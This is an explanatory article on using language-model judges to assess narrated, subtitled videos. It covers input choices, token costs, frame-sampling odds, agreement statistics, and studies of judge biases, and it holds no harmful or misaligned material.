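# Language Models as Judges of Narrated, Subtitled Video: Their Limits and How to Assess Quality Despite Them

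## What an automated judge of narrated video has to assess

An automated judge is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted or trained to score or compare outputs in place of a human rater. Research papers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Researchers first used it on written answers and now apply it to video too, including the narrated, subtitled lessons that AI systems can produce in large numbers. These videos are harder to grade than a page of text because pictures, speech, on-screen words and the timing between them each carry part of the meaning, and a judge may receive only some of these. Anyone with hundreds of videos to check needs to know what a score is based on before acting on it.

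### How people prompt a judge, and why the method spread

A judge's prompt contains the material, the criteria and the form the verdict should take. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic forms. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a numerical score. Either prompt can also include a reference solution. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as systems are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

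A rubric is a written list of criteria. In the strict form that *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, so it doesn't have to compare two outputs or apply a numeric scale consistently. Other researchers use the word for a scale with written descriptions of its scores. For a teaching video, a judge might pick the clearer of two versions of a lesson in a pairwise comparison, rate clarity from 1 to 5 in a scoring task, or check a rubric item such as "every chart axis carries the right label".

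Zheng's group produced the result that made language models respectable as judges. They collected answers to 80 two-part questions from six chatbots, then had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time, which is the source of the often repeated "over 80% agreement". With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Agreement ranged from about 70% when two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was plainly better. The finding is dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old, and the study tested only text, not images or sound.

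Automated judges appealed to researchers because they work at scale and give a written explanation with each score. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% used an automated judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. The method is also used outside language research. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counts 7 healthcare studies in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

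Only 16% of the 2025 papers in the survey by Yang and colleagues compared the judge with human ratings. In a hand-checked subset, judges' scores correlated moderately well with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and for coherence was around 0.4 or lower. This is a problem for video because an assessor mostly needs to know about specific qualities.

### An eight-minute lesson with four faults

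An invented example will help to keep the specifics in view. Suppose an AI system has produced an eight-minute lesson on how a central bank's interest rate affects inflation, with a synthetic narrator, animated charts and subtitles. It has four faults:

- (a) For three seconds, a chart's vertical axis reads "unemployment" where it should read "inflation".
- (b) The narrator says that inflation "rises" while the line on screen falls.
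- (c) The subtitles appear 1.5 seconds after the words they transcribe.
- (d) The argument depends on the "real" interest rate, roughly the rate after subtracting inflation, and the lesson never explains the idea.

An attentive viewer could catch all four, but whether an automated judge could depends first on what it is grading. Papers use "video evaluation" for at least three different tasks.

### Three tasks under one name

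One job is grading a written answer about a video. Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2023), in *Video-ChatGPT*, built a system that answers questions about videos, then had GPT-3.5 rate its answers from 1 to 5 on points such as correctness and grasp of the order of events. *Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025) uses a similar prompt. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the predicted answer, and a score of 3 or more out of 5 counts as correct. The prompt does not include the video, which the judge does not need for this purpose. But a judge of this kind would grade only another model's answer to a question about the interest-rate lesson, not the lesson itself.

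Despite its name, *VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges that receive video but grade only text responses. Even for grading text about a video, detailed written descriptions were a poor substitute for the video frames. Text-only Qwen3 judges given such descriptions did worse than Qwen2.5-VL judges given the frames.

A second job is grading the transcript or script. In *CourseBlueprint* (2026), a system that generates lesson videos, a Gemini-Flash judge scores teaching quality from the narration together with a map of the concepts, a profile of the learner or a list of planned visual hooks. It does not receive the rendered video. In the example lesson, this is enough to find fault (d), because the explanation is missing from the narration. Fault (b) is harder to find because the transcript contains "rises" but not the falling line. A judge that has the inflation figures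 might flag the word if it is wrong, but if the narrator is right and the chart is wrong, the transcript contains no error to flag. A plain transcript contains no evidence of faults (a) and (c).

The third job is grading the video itself, but judges described as doing this often receive only part of the video. In *From Content Generation to Learning Support* (2026), GPT-4o scores the narration from the script, Gemini-2.5-Flash scores sampled frames for layout and visual richness, and people assess how well the video teaches. The frame judge scores each still separately and the final mark is an average, so no step compares a frame with the words spoken over it. A three-second fault in an eight-minute video, about 0.6% of the running time, would also barely change the average. *ReVAgent* (2026) does more to match human judgment, calibrating its judge on ratings from 45 people, but that judge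 receives the problem statement and video frames without the sound, so it cannot detect subtitles that lag behind the speech.

*DATAREEL* (Mahbub, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) separates judging the code from judging the video more clearly than most. It covers short animated charts with subtitles, which AI models create by writing code. Gemini 3 Pro first grades the code and its subtitle text on qualities that can be inferred from the source. It then compares pairs of finished videos on whether the charts are readable, whether the subtitles fit the animation in time and meaning, and whether the style matches a reference image. The second step is needed because code can run without an error and still produce a chart with its labels cut off.

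### What there is to assess

Put together, the demands of a narrated, subtitled video look like this.

| What to assess | What an assessor needs | Fault in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in speech and on screen | Words and picture | (a) |
| Match between narration and picture | Both, at the same moment | (b) |
| Subtitle accuracy and timing | Subtitles, speech and a clock | (c) |
| Pacing | Speech, picture changes and a clock | |
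| Voice | Sound | |
| Legibility | Picture at full size | |
| Fit to the viewer | Content and a description of the viewer | (d) |

Published judges cover this list unevenly. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), which presents a judge for teaching videos, is one of the most complete. The judge has ten criteria, each marked with the evidence it needs. Factual accuracy needs the transcript and picture, visual design needs the picture, and pacing needs the transcript and audio. Topic coverage, vocabulary and attention to prerequisites need only the transcript. None of the ten criteria covers subtitles or voice quality.

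The subtitle criterion in *DATAREEL* fills only part of the gap. Mahbub and colleagues left out spoken narration to simplify the task, so their judge compares subtitles with the animation but not with a voice. When they manually inspected 25 videos from each generating model, they found animations that began well after the matching subtitle, and text, axes and legends that overlapped or ran off the frame. A transcript would show none of these ordinary production faults.

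Fit to the viewer differs from the rest because a judge can't assess it without knowing who the viewer is. Dong and colleagues give their judge a learner profile with the student's school grade, attention budget, and lists of what the student already knows and lacks. Fault (d) matters for a fifteen-year-old learning about interest rates for the first time, but a second-year economics student may be better off without the missing explanation.

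Pacing is similar, though part of it can be measured. *CourseBlueprint*, for instance, computes words per minute by aligning the script with the audio. Whether 160 words a minute is too fast depends on the listener and on how much is happening on screen.

### Putting a number on agreement

Researchers test whether a judge's scores are meaningful by comparing them with human ratings of the same items. They mostly use five statistics, which can give conflicting results for the same judge. The examples below use invented ratings unless they name a source.

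Mean absolute error is the average gap between the judge's score and the person's, in points on the scale. If a person scores three lessons 4, 2 and 5 and the judge scores them 5, 2 and 3, the gaps are 1, 0 and 2, and the error is 1.0. A judge that gives every lesson a 3 will have a low error whenever people avoid the ends of the scale, even though it doesn't distinguish good lessons from bad ones.

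Cohen's kappa measures how well two raters agree on labels such as "pass" and "fail", correcting for the agreement they would reach by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes two raters who each use one label 95% of the time. They would agree by chance on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90%, which sounds excellent, gives a kappa of about −0.05.

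This happens easily with video. In *CodingVBench* (2026), people marked 230 of 239 videos made with code as having completed the task. A rule that accepts every video without looking at it would agree with 96.2% of those labels, but its kappa would be 0. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, and it can also handle more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales.

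Spearman's rho compares rankings and ignores the size of the scores. With n items and no ties, it is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a person ranks four lessons A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them B, A, C, D. The ranks of A and B each differ by one, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 0.8.

Kendall's tau compares the same rankings pair by pair. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four lessons make six pairs. The judge ranks five pairs in the same order as the person and one in the opposite order, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

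Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the item that the person prefers. In the same example it is 5 out of 6, or 83%, compared with an expected 50% for random guessing. The result also depends on how ties are scored. *Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation* (2026), for example, awards half a point when the automatic metric scores the two systems equally.

A judge that marks every lesson exactly one point too high has a perfect rho, tau and pairwise accuracy, but a mean absolute error of 1.0. It can reliably choose the better of two drafts, but it can't enforce a pass mark of 4 because it would pass lessons that deserve a 3. The two rank correlations also treat large mistakes differently. If the judge ranks the best of the four lessons last and keeps the others in order, tau is 0 but rho is −0.2, because rho squares the distance each lesson has moved.

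### Why agreement between people is the yardstick

There is no fixed passing score for any of these measures, because people do not fully agree with one another either. In the *DATAREEL* comparisons, two human raters chose the same overall result 81.3% of the time (kappa 0.58). Gemini 3 Pro matched them 76.7% and 74.7% of the time, slightly less often than they matched each other. The two people who checked preference pairs for Waheed and colleagues agreed on which of two text responses to a video was better 94.8% of the time (kappa 0.895), so 76% agreement would be poor for a judge on that task.

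Comparing an automated judge with human judgment requires more than one human rater. *Helping Figures Tell their Story!* (2026), on videos that explain scientific figures, picks its judge by Kendall's tau against a single annotator. This test can rank candidate judges, but it cannot show how closely a second person would have agreed with the annotator. A judge's consistency with itself does not replace a second rater. The Gemini-Flash judge in *CourseBlueprint* gave almost the same scores on three repeated runs, but a judge that made the same mistake each time would also score consistently.

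Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. They set aside one annotator and check, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees more closely with the remaining annotators. They repeat this for every annotator, with a small allowance in the judge's favour because people cost more. If the judge has a statistically significant advantage over at least half of the annotators, they consider it justified to use the judge in place of human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items, which is feasible for most video projects.

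A judge that matches human ratings may still be wrong, because human raters can miss errors. The twelve experts who rated teaching videos for Dong and colleagues agreed only moderately with one another, with an alpha of 0.38. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The judge, running on gemini-3-flash, flagged the error, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct before they saw the judge's comments. A comparison with their scores alone would therefore count the judge's objection against it.

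## Choosing what the judge receives: frames, sound and transcript

Before an automated judge scores a video, software converts it into something a model can process, such as a transcript or a set of still images. The judge scores only this converted input. If two videos produce the same input, they will get the same score, apart from random variation between runs, however different they look to a viewer.

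If someone corrects the mislabelled axis in the interest-rate lesson and submits both versions, a judge that receives only the transcript, or frames that all miss those three seconds, gets identical input for the two files. A better prompt or a stronger model can't help it tell them apart. The judge might still mark the faulty version down because the other charts look careless, and across hundreds of videos that kind of guess could even correlate with human scores, but it would mark the corrected version down just as much.

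### Four routes from video to model

The transcript is the smallest input, at about 1,200 words for the eight-minute lesson if the narrator speaks 150 words a minute. A text-only judge gets the argument, the order of the points and the vocabulary, but nothing on screen and none of the narrator's tone, emphasis or pauses. If the transcript is the original script, it shows what the synthetic voice was supposed to say, so it can't reveal a skipped sentence or a mangled name. A transcript that speech-recognition software makes from the finished soundtrack can reveal these errors, although the software sometimes hides a mispronunciation by writing the correct word.

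Adding sampled frames lets the judge see layout, charts and on-screen text at the sampled moments, but it still gets no sound and misses any movement between frames. Both the frames and the transcript need timestamps, or the judge can't tell which words accompanied which chart and may miss fault (b). APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, found in its own tests that several GPT and Grok models could describe a clip's content and order from four frames, but the user had to write the timing into the prompt.

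A third option is to have one model describe the scenes in writing and pass the descriptions to a text-only judge. This adds a second step at which information can be lost. For example, a model might describe the faulty chart as "a line graph of inflation" and leave out the wrong label. Descriptions were a poor substitute for frames in tests by Waheed and colleagues. Descriptions are more useful when they answer a specific request, such as copying out every axis label exactly.

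The last route is to send picture and sound together to an omni-modal model, which accepts text, audio, and images or video. It is the only one of the four routes that preserves the voice itself, and it keeps speech and picture synchronized without extra work. But even with "native video" input, the model receives only a sample of the frames, usually one per second.

The table shows when the evidence for each fault can reach the judge. It assumes that the written descriptions come with the narration.

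| Input | (a) Wrong axis label for 3 seconds | (b) "Rises" over a falling line | (c) Subtitles 1.5 seconds late | (d) Unexplained idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | No | Only the word | No | Yes |
| Transcript and frames | If a frame lands on it | If both have timestamps | If both have precise timestamps | Yes |
| Written descriptions | If the describer copies the label | If the describer notes direction and time | Unlikely | Yes |
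| Video and sound | If the label is legible | Yes | To within about a second | Yes |

Some judges do not use all the evidence they receive. A missing channel does not always change the scores much, which is why Dong and colleagues also ran their EduPanel judge on transcripts alone.

### What current models accept, and at what cost

The choice of model may rule out the last route. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text and images as inputs and marks audio and video as unsupported. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* entry lists the same inputs for the newer model, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. Roboflow, which hosts AI models, says Claude Fable 5.1 also takes text and images. An assessor using any of these models has to extract the frames and transcribe the speech first.

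Gemini models accept video files with their sound. Google says that, by default, the models receive one frame per second, a timestamp for each second, and single-channel audio at 1Kbps. It warns that sampling one frame per second can miss detail in fast action. Developers can set a different frame rate or submit only part of a video.

Resolution matters as much as frame rate. Models process video and sound as tokens, small units that also determine the price. Google's *Media resolution* guide gives 70 tokens per video frame as the default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, 280 at the high setting, and 25 per second of sound. It recommends the high setting for video with dense text or small details, so the default is probably the wrong choice for a lesson built on labelled charts.

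Separate stills use far more tokens. OpenAI divides an image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels and counts 1.2 tokens for each. A full-HD frame, 1920 × 1080 pixels, needs 60 × 34 = 2,040 patches, or 2,448 tokens. Anthropic's *Vision* guide uses 28-pixel squares and gives 2,691 tokens for the same frame on its recent models. The totals for the eight-minute lesson, excluding the prompt and transcript, are as follows.

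| Input for 480 seconds of video | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemini, 1 frame per second, default resolution, with sound | 45,600 |
| Gemini, 1 frame per second, high resolution, with sound | 146,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 64 full-HD stills | 156,672 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 480 full-HD stills | 1,175,040 |
| Recent Claude models, 64 full-HD stills | 172,224 |
| Recent Claude models, 480 full-HD stills | 1,291,680 |

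One full-HD still per second doesn't fit into either company's model, since GPT-6 Astra can hold 1,050,000 tokens at once and Claude Fable 5.1 one million. The token limit is the obstacle, not the cap on images per request, which is 1,500 at OpenAI and 600 for most Claude models. Sixty-four stills fit, and cost about $1.57 with GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, or about $1.38 with Claude Fable 5.2 at the $8 per million listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. That is affordable for one lesson but adds up over several hundred, especially if the judge has a separate prompt for each criterion.

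Shrinking the frames saves money but makes the text in them harder to read. OpenAI's low-detail setting reduces a full-HD frame to 512 × 288 pixels and 173 tokens, so all 480 frames would take about 83,000 tokens. An axis label would shrink from 24 pixels high to about 6. At 1280 × 720, the 480 frames would take about 530,000 tokens. They would fit in the context window, but OpenAI doubles the input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so the request would cost about $10.60.

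Models can have trouble with charts even at full size. OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with graphs whose lines differ in colour or style, such as solid and dashed, and recommends enlarging small text. Anthropic says that heavy image compression can make text hard to read, and suggests cropping oversized images without removing context the model needs. For fault (a), a sharp crop that includes the chart and its axes may be a better use of tokens than the whole frame.

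APIYI warns that some services drop a video before it reaches the model, which then produces an answer anyway. The input token count in the response shows whether this happened. A ten-second clip should use about 700 tokens on Gemini, so a count of a few dozen means that no video arrived. Anyone running a judge over hundreds of lessons can catch this by storing the input token count beside each score. Similarly, Claude receives only the first frame of an animated image.

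### How often a sample catches a brief fault

For evenly spaced frames, the chance of catching a brief fault is easy to calculate. Let g be the gap between frames in seconds, d the time for which the fault is visible, and let the first frame fall at a random point within the first gap. The chance that at least one frame shows the fault is

P = min(1, d ÷ g).

If a fault lasts at least as long as the gap between frames, at least one frame will land on it. If it is shorter, a fault of d seconds has a d/g chance of being hit by a frame, where g is the gap in seconds and the frames are randomly placed relative to the fault.

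With 64 frames spread evenly over eight minutes, the gap between frames is 480 ÷ 64 = 7.5 seconds. The wrong axis label is on screen for 3 seconds, so the chance that a frame captures it is 3 ÷ 7.5 = 40%. At one frame per second, the label always appears in about three frames. A frame every 3 seconds would be enough to guarantee capturing it once, which takes 160 frames. As full-HD stills for GPT-6 Astra, those 160 frames would cost about $7.83, five times the price of the 64-frame sample, partly because they cross the threshold for double pricing.

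Running the judge again may not help, because if the software picks the same 64 frames each time, the second run misses whatever the first one missed, and the two scores may agree perfectly. Choosing a new random starting point for the second run raises the chance of catching the label in at least one of the two runs from 40% to 1 − 0.6² = 64%. Placing the second set of frames halfway between those of the first raises it to 80% at the same cost.

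The judge needs at least two frames of a movement to detect it. If the movement lasts d seconds and frames are g seconds apart, the chance of getting two is d ÷ g − 1, limited to between 0 and 1. For a line that takes four seconds to animate, sampling every 7.5 seconds never gives two frames of the movement, while sampling every second gives four. In fault (b), a single still may be enough if the finished line stays on screen, but not if the narrator is describing a marker as it moves.

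The late subtitles are a different problem because the delay affects the whole lesson. Suppose the narrator speaks continuously and the subtitle should change every four seconds. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the previous subtitle is still showing 37.5% of the time, or in about 24 of the 64 frames. Even a sparse sample therefore contains plenty of visual evidence. But the judge also needs to know the exact word spoken at each of those moments, which requires the sound or a transcript with a time for every word.

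All these figures are upper limits on detection. The chance that the judge detects a fault is the probability that the sample contains it, times the probability that it is legible there, times the probability that the judge notices it. Only the first probability can be calculated in advance. If the second and third were, for illustration, 80% and 70%, the 64-frame judge would find the wrong label about 22% of the time.

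### Searching for frames instead of spacing them

Evenly spaced frames mostly show moments when nothing of interest happens. T* (Ye et al., 2025) instead searches a long video for the few frames relevant to a given question. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced a Google mode in which the model can move around the timeline, load parts of the transcript, sound or picture, and change the frame rate and resolution as it goes. Google reports that on long videos this mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens, with quality about 7% higher.

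Searching works well when the judge is asked about something specific. If the question is "Does the vertical axis read 'inflation' whenever the narrator discusses the inflation chart?", the judge can find the passage in the transcript and load the frames around it. A broad question such as "Is anything wrong with this video?" gives the judge much less guidance. If it relies on the transcript to choose frames, it may never load the three seconds in which the axis is mislabeled, because nothing in the narration indicates the error.

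Google recommends the agentic mode for long videos and for questions about particular moments, and the fixed one-frame-per-second mode for tasks that need frame-level precision across the whole clip. Inspecting an eight-minute lesson for unknown faults is closer to the second case, even though the lesson exceeds Google's five-minute mark for short clips.

Selective viewing also makes S(v) depend on the prompt and on the model's choices during that run, so the formula d ÷ g no longer applies. The response lists each time the model loaded something, but in Google's example the entries contain only an identifier and a signature. Because they don't identify the stretch of video involved, an assessor couldn't use them to confirm that the judge had seen every chart. A sensible compromise is to run a fixed-rate pass over the whole lesson first, then use search for the specific checks on a rubric.

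### Omni-Judge: a judge that receives picture and sound

The most direct test of the fourth route is *Omni-Judge* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, February 2026). It used 300 prompts that real users had written for video generators. OpenAI's Sora 2 made a ten-second clip from each prompt and Google's Veo 3 made an eight-second one, all with sound. Six PhD students with experience of audio-video generation rated the clips from 1 to 5 on nine criteria.

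The judge was Qwen3-Omni, an open omni-modal model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. For each criterion, it received a separate instruction and only the relevant channels; for audio quality, it received the sound alone. Liang and colleagues then compared the human scores with those from Qwen3-Omni and from older specialised metrics, which are programs that each measure one property, such as whether sound and movement coincide.

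The table gives Kendall's tau with the human scores, adjusted for ties. "Best metric" is the specialised metric with the highest tau on those clips, which slightly overstates the metrics' performance where there were several to choose from. The last two columns are average scores on the Sora 2 clips.

| Criterion | Sora 2: judge | Sora 2: best metric | Veo 3: judge | Veo 3: best metric | Human average | Judge average |
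|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound fits picture | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 4.01 | 4.18 |
| Sound fits prompt | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 3.82 | 2.52 |
| Picture fits prompt | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 4.73 | 4.82 |
| Sound, picture and prompt agree | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 4.02 | 4.73 |
| Synchronisation | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 4.37 |
| Video quality | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 4.32 | 4.47 |
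| Audio quality | 0.16 | none | 0.09 | none | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Visual appeal | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 3.81 | 4.63 |
| Appeal of the sound | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 3.37 | 3.46 |

These correlations are weak. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.29 means the judge ordered about 65% of pairs the same way people did, and 0.02 means 51%, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. With 300 clips, chance alone produces values of around 0.04 in either direction, and somewhat more when there are many ties.

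Liang and colleagues conclude that the judge excels at assessing meaning, specifically whether sound and picture match the prompt, and falls short on fine perceptual detail. The Sora 2 results support the first half of that conclusion. On Veo 3, a specialised metric had a slightly higher tau than the judge on all three of the criteria they single out, but the differences are so small that the result is best described as a draw. The metric Synchformer did better than the judge on synchronisation for both generators, and by a wide margin on Veo 3.

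The judge's average score shows little about how well it ranks clips. On video quality, its average was within 0.15 points of the human one, but its scores had almost no relation to which clips people thought looked better. It ranked clips best on whether the sound fits the prompt, where its average was 1.3 points too harsh. Comparing only the averages would have led an assessor to trust the judge more on video quality than on sound.

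The judge's written explanations may be more useful than its scores. In one case it wrote that a car losing a wheel should skid, not flip over, and in another that cola was spraying from the wrong end of the bottle. Each comment helped correct the clip. But these are two selected examples, and the study doesn't measure how often such comments are right.

### Does the frame rate explain the weak results?

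Liang and colleagues attribute the poor results on video quality and synchronisation to limited temporal resolution. Flicker, frozen frames and slight delays between lips and speech can fall between the frames the judge receives. If sampling were the main cause, more frames per second should help.

In tests, raising the frame rate did not steadily improve the results. With the version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before answering, tau for video quality peaked at three frames per second, reaching 0.126 for Sora 2 and 0.047 for Veo 3. Tau for synchronisation on Veo 3 peaked at five frames per second, reaching 0.093. For synchronisation on Sora 2, the paper gives the peak as five frames per second in one paragraph and two in another, but the highest value it reports, 0.144, is practically the same as the 0.142 in the main results. The choice of model version made a bigger difference in at least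 one case. At three frames per second on Sora 2, the version without the reasoning step reached only 0.028 for video quality, compared with 0.126 for the version with it.

Liang and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen3-Omni's developers trained it at low frame rates to save tokens, so it may not use extra frames well. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. If it is right, adding frames is wasteful with this model but might be worthwhile with another.

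The judge received no frames when it scored audio quality, the appeal of the sound, and the match between sound and prompt. Its average tau on those three criteria was 0.24 for Sora 2 and 0.15 for Veo 3, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 on the six criteria that include video. The judge seems to agree less with people when pictures are involved, but its agreement is poor even without them.

Part of the weakness probably comes from the human scores. People gave the Sora 2 clips an average of 4.73 out of 5 for matching the prompt. If each clip had one whole-number rating, which the reported averages suggest, at least 73% of the clips must have scored the maximum. More than half of all possible pairs would then be ties, with no human preference for the judge to match. The remaining differences would depend heavily on one person's choice between a 4 and a 5. Liang and colleagues don't report how closely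 the raters agreed, so we can't tell how high a tau even a very good judge could have reached.

Bunched human ratings can't explain everything, however. On synchronisation the human average was 3.41, well below the ceiling, and the metric Synchformer was compared with the same ratings. The judge's scores were the ones bunched near the top, with an average of 4.37, which means at least two-thirds of them must have been 4 or 5. A judge that gives so many clips high scores has little chance of ranking them by synchronisation, whatever the frame rate.

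These results may not hold for a larger, newer model judging an eight-minute lesson. Qwen3-Omni is small by current standards, the clips are short scenes without subtitles, and the Sora product closed in April 2026, according to a later note on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) page. Anyone planning to rely on a native-video judge can cheaply repeat the frame-rate test on a few dozen of their own lessons, scoring each at one, two and four frames per second and checking whether agreement with human ratings improves. If it doesn't, the extra tokens would be better used for higher resolution or a separate tool for timing.

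## Testing whether the judge uses the picture and the sound

Sending frames and sound to a judge doesn't guarantee that they affect its score. In fault (b), the narrator says inflation "rises" while the line on screen falls. A judge that receives both could still give the passage a high mark because the sentence is clear and sounds like economics. Its scores might also agree well with human scores across a batch, since in most lessons the words match the picture and reading the words is enough. To find out what a judge relies on, an evaluator has to change the picture or the sound and check whether the score changes.

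### What happens when researchers remove the image

The simplest test is an input ablation, which removes one modality from the judge's input. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tried this on judges that compare two written answers to a question about a still image. They measured accuracy as how often the judge picked the answer that people preferred, and defined the image reliance score as accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it. GPT-4o reached 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it on one benchmark, and 61.1% and 57.9% on another. None of the six judges lost much more than four points without the image, and two LLaVA models did slightly better without it on one benchmark.

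Zou and colleagues trace this to what they call informativeness bias, a preference for the more detailed answer even when it contradicts the image. One question asks for a park's name, which the photograph doesn't show. The correct answer says so, but the judge prefers an answer that supplies a name. To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, then divided the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer. The GPT-4o judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

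The overall figure is as high as 66.5% only because the second kind of pair makes up just 32% of the benchmark (0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 ≈ 66.4). With equal numbers of each kind, the same judge would score about 56%. A video judge's score could be inflated in the same way if most of the lessons in a batch were good. A preference for long answers explains only part of the bias, which fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points when Zou and colleagues compared answers of similar length.

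These judges did make some use of the image, since removing it worsened the bias by up to 18.6 points. The image mattered more when the less informative answer was the right one, so a small average drop can hide use of the picture on the few items that need it. The ablation is more informative if the evaluator also runs it on passages where only the picture can settle the question.

Zou and colleagues tested a partial remedy called BIRCH. The judge first corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrections into one reference text, and then compares the answers with it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On the pairs where informativeness misleads, it rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance. Adding an ordinary caption of the image didn't help GPT-4o, perhaps because captions often leave out the detail in dispute. The closest equivalent for a lesson would be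 to have the judge check each claim in the narration against the chart before giving a score.

### How a plausible explanation changes the verdict

A narrated lesson fluently explains nearly everything it shows. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how such explanations affect judges of still images. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation accompanying the answer. In the main test, 14 judges assessed 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

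Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With a plain justification written by GPT-5.4 mini, they rejected 29.7%. They rejected 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 29.9% with arguments built on deliberate persuasion techniques, so these techniques were no more effective than a plain justification. Explanations also made the judges less likely to reject right answers. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two percentage points, which doesn't show most of the decline in rejecting wrong answers.

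Signal detection theory separates a judge's leniency from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Let W be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z turns each share into a position on the standard normal curve.

- Discriminability: d′ = z(W) − z(R). A higher value means the judge separates right from wrong better.
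- Criterion: c = ½[z(W) + z(R)]. A lower value means the judge accepts more of everything.

Without explanations, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 40.6% of wrong answers and 6.1% of right ones (d′ = 1.31, c = −0.89). With step-by-step reasoning, it rejected 30.2% and 3.6% (d′ = 1.28, c = −1.16). It separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before but was more lenient. The average across all 14 judges followed the same pattern. If a video judge behaves like this, a stricter pass mark might catch some of the missed faults while failing more good lessons.

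Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions in the main test, rejecting more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. But Luna became more lenient on a separate set of images, so its main result may not carry over to other material. The pictures also mattered for most judges. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blanks for 11 judges, d′ fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition.

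In a test with 12 judges, a plain explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%. Drawing a red box around the object that the wrong answer named lowered it further, to 50.3%, even though the box drew attention to the evidence against that answer. An evaluator whose lessons use arrows or highlights on charts should include charts marked this way in the test.

Cai and colleagues also changed the prompt. On average, judges rejected more wrong answers when told to decide conservatively or to answer the question themselves before judging. But the conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B and lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B, so each judge should be tested separately.

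### How far words alone can go

Waheed and colleagues found that descriptions are a poor substitute for frames when judges grade written answers about videos, but their detailed results are more mixed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the descriptions for the text-only judges. The first two result columns below show Spearman's rho between the judge's ratings and the intended ratings, which came from the automated process that created the answers. The last column shows how often the judge rated a correct answer about a long video above a wrong one.

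| Judge | Input | LLaVA test set | VCG test set | Long videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, five sizes from 0.6B to 14B | Descriptions | 0.64 to 0.78 | 0.58 to 0.66 | 0.58 to 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Frames | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Frames | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Frames | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Frames | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that video input is crucial, but the advantage is clear only for the two largest models. The 3B judge with frames did worse than every text-only judge in all three columns, and so did the 7B judge on long videos. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of frames from that of model size, because no text-only judge had more than 14 billion parameters. A small judge may do better with a large model's description than with frames it can't interpret well.

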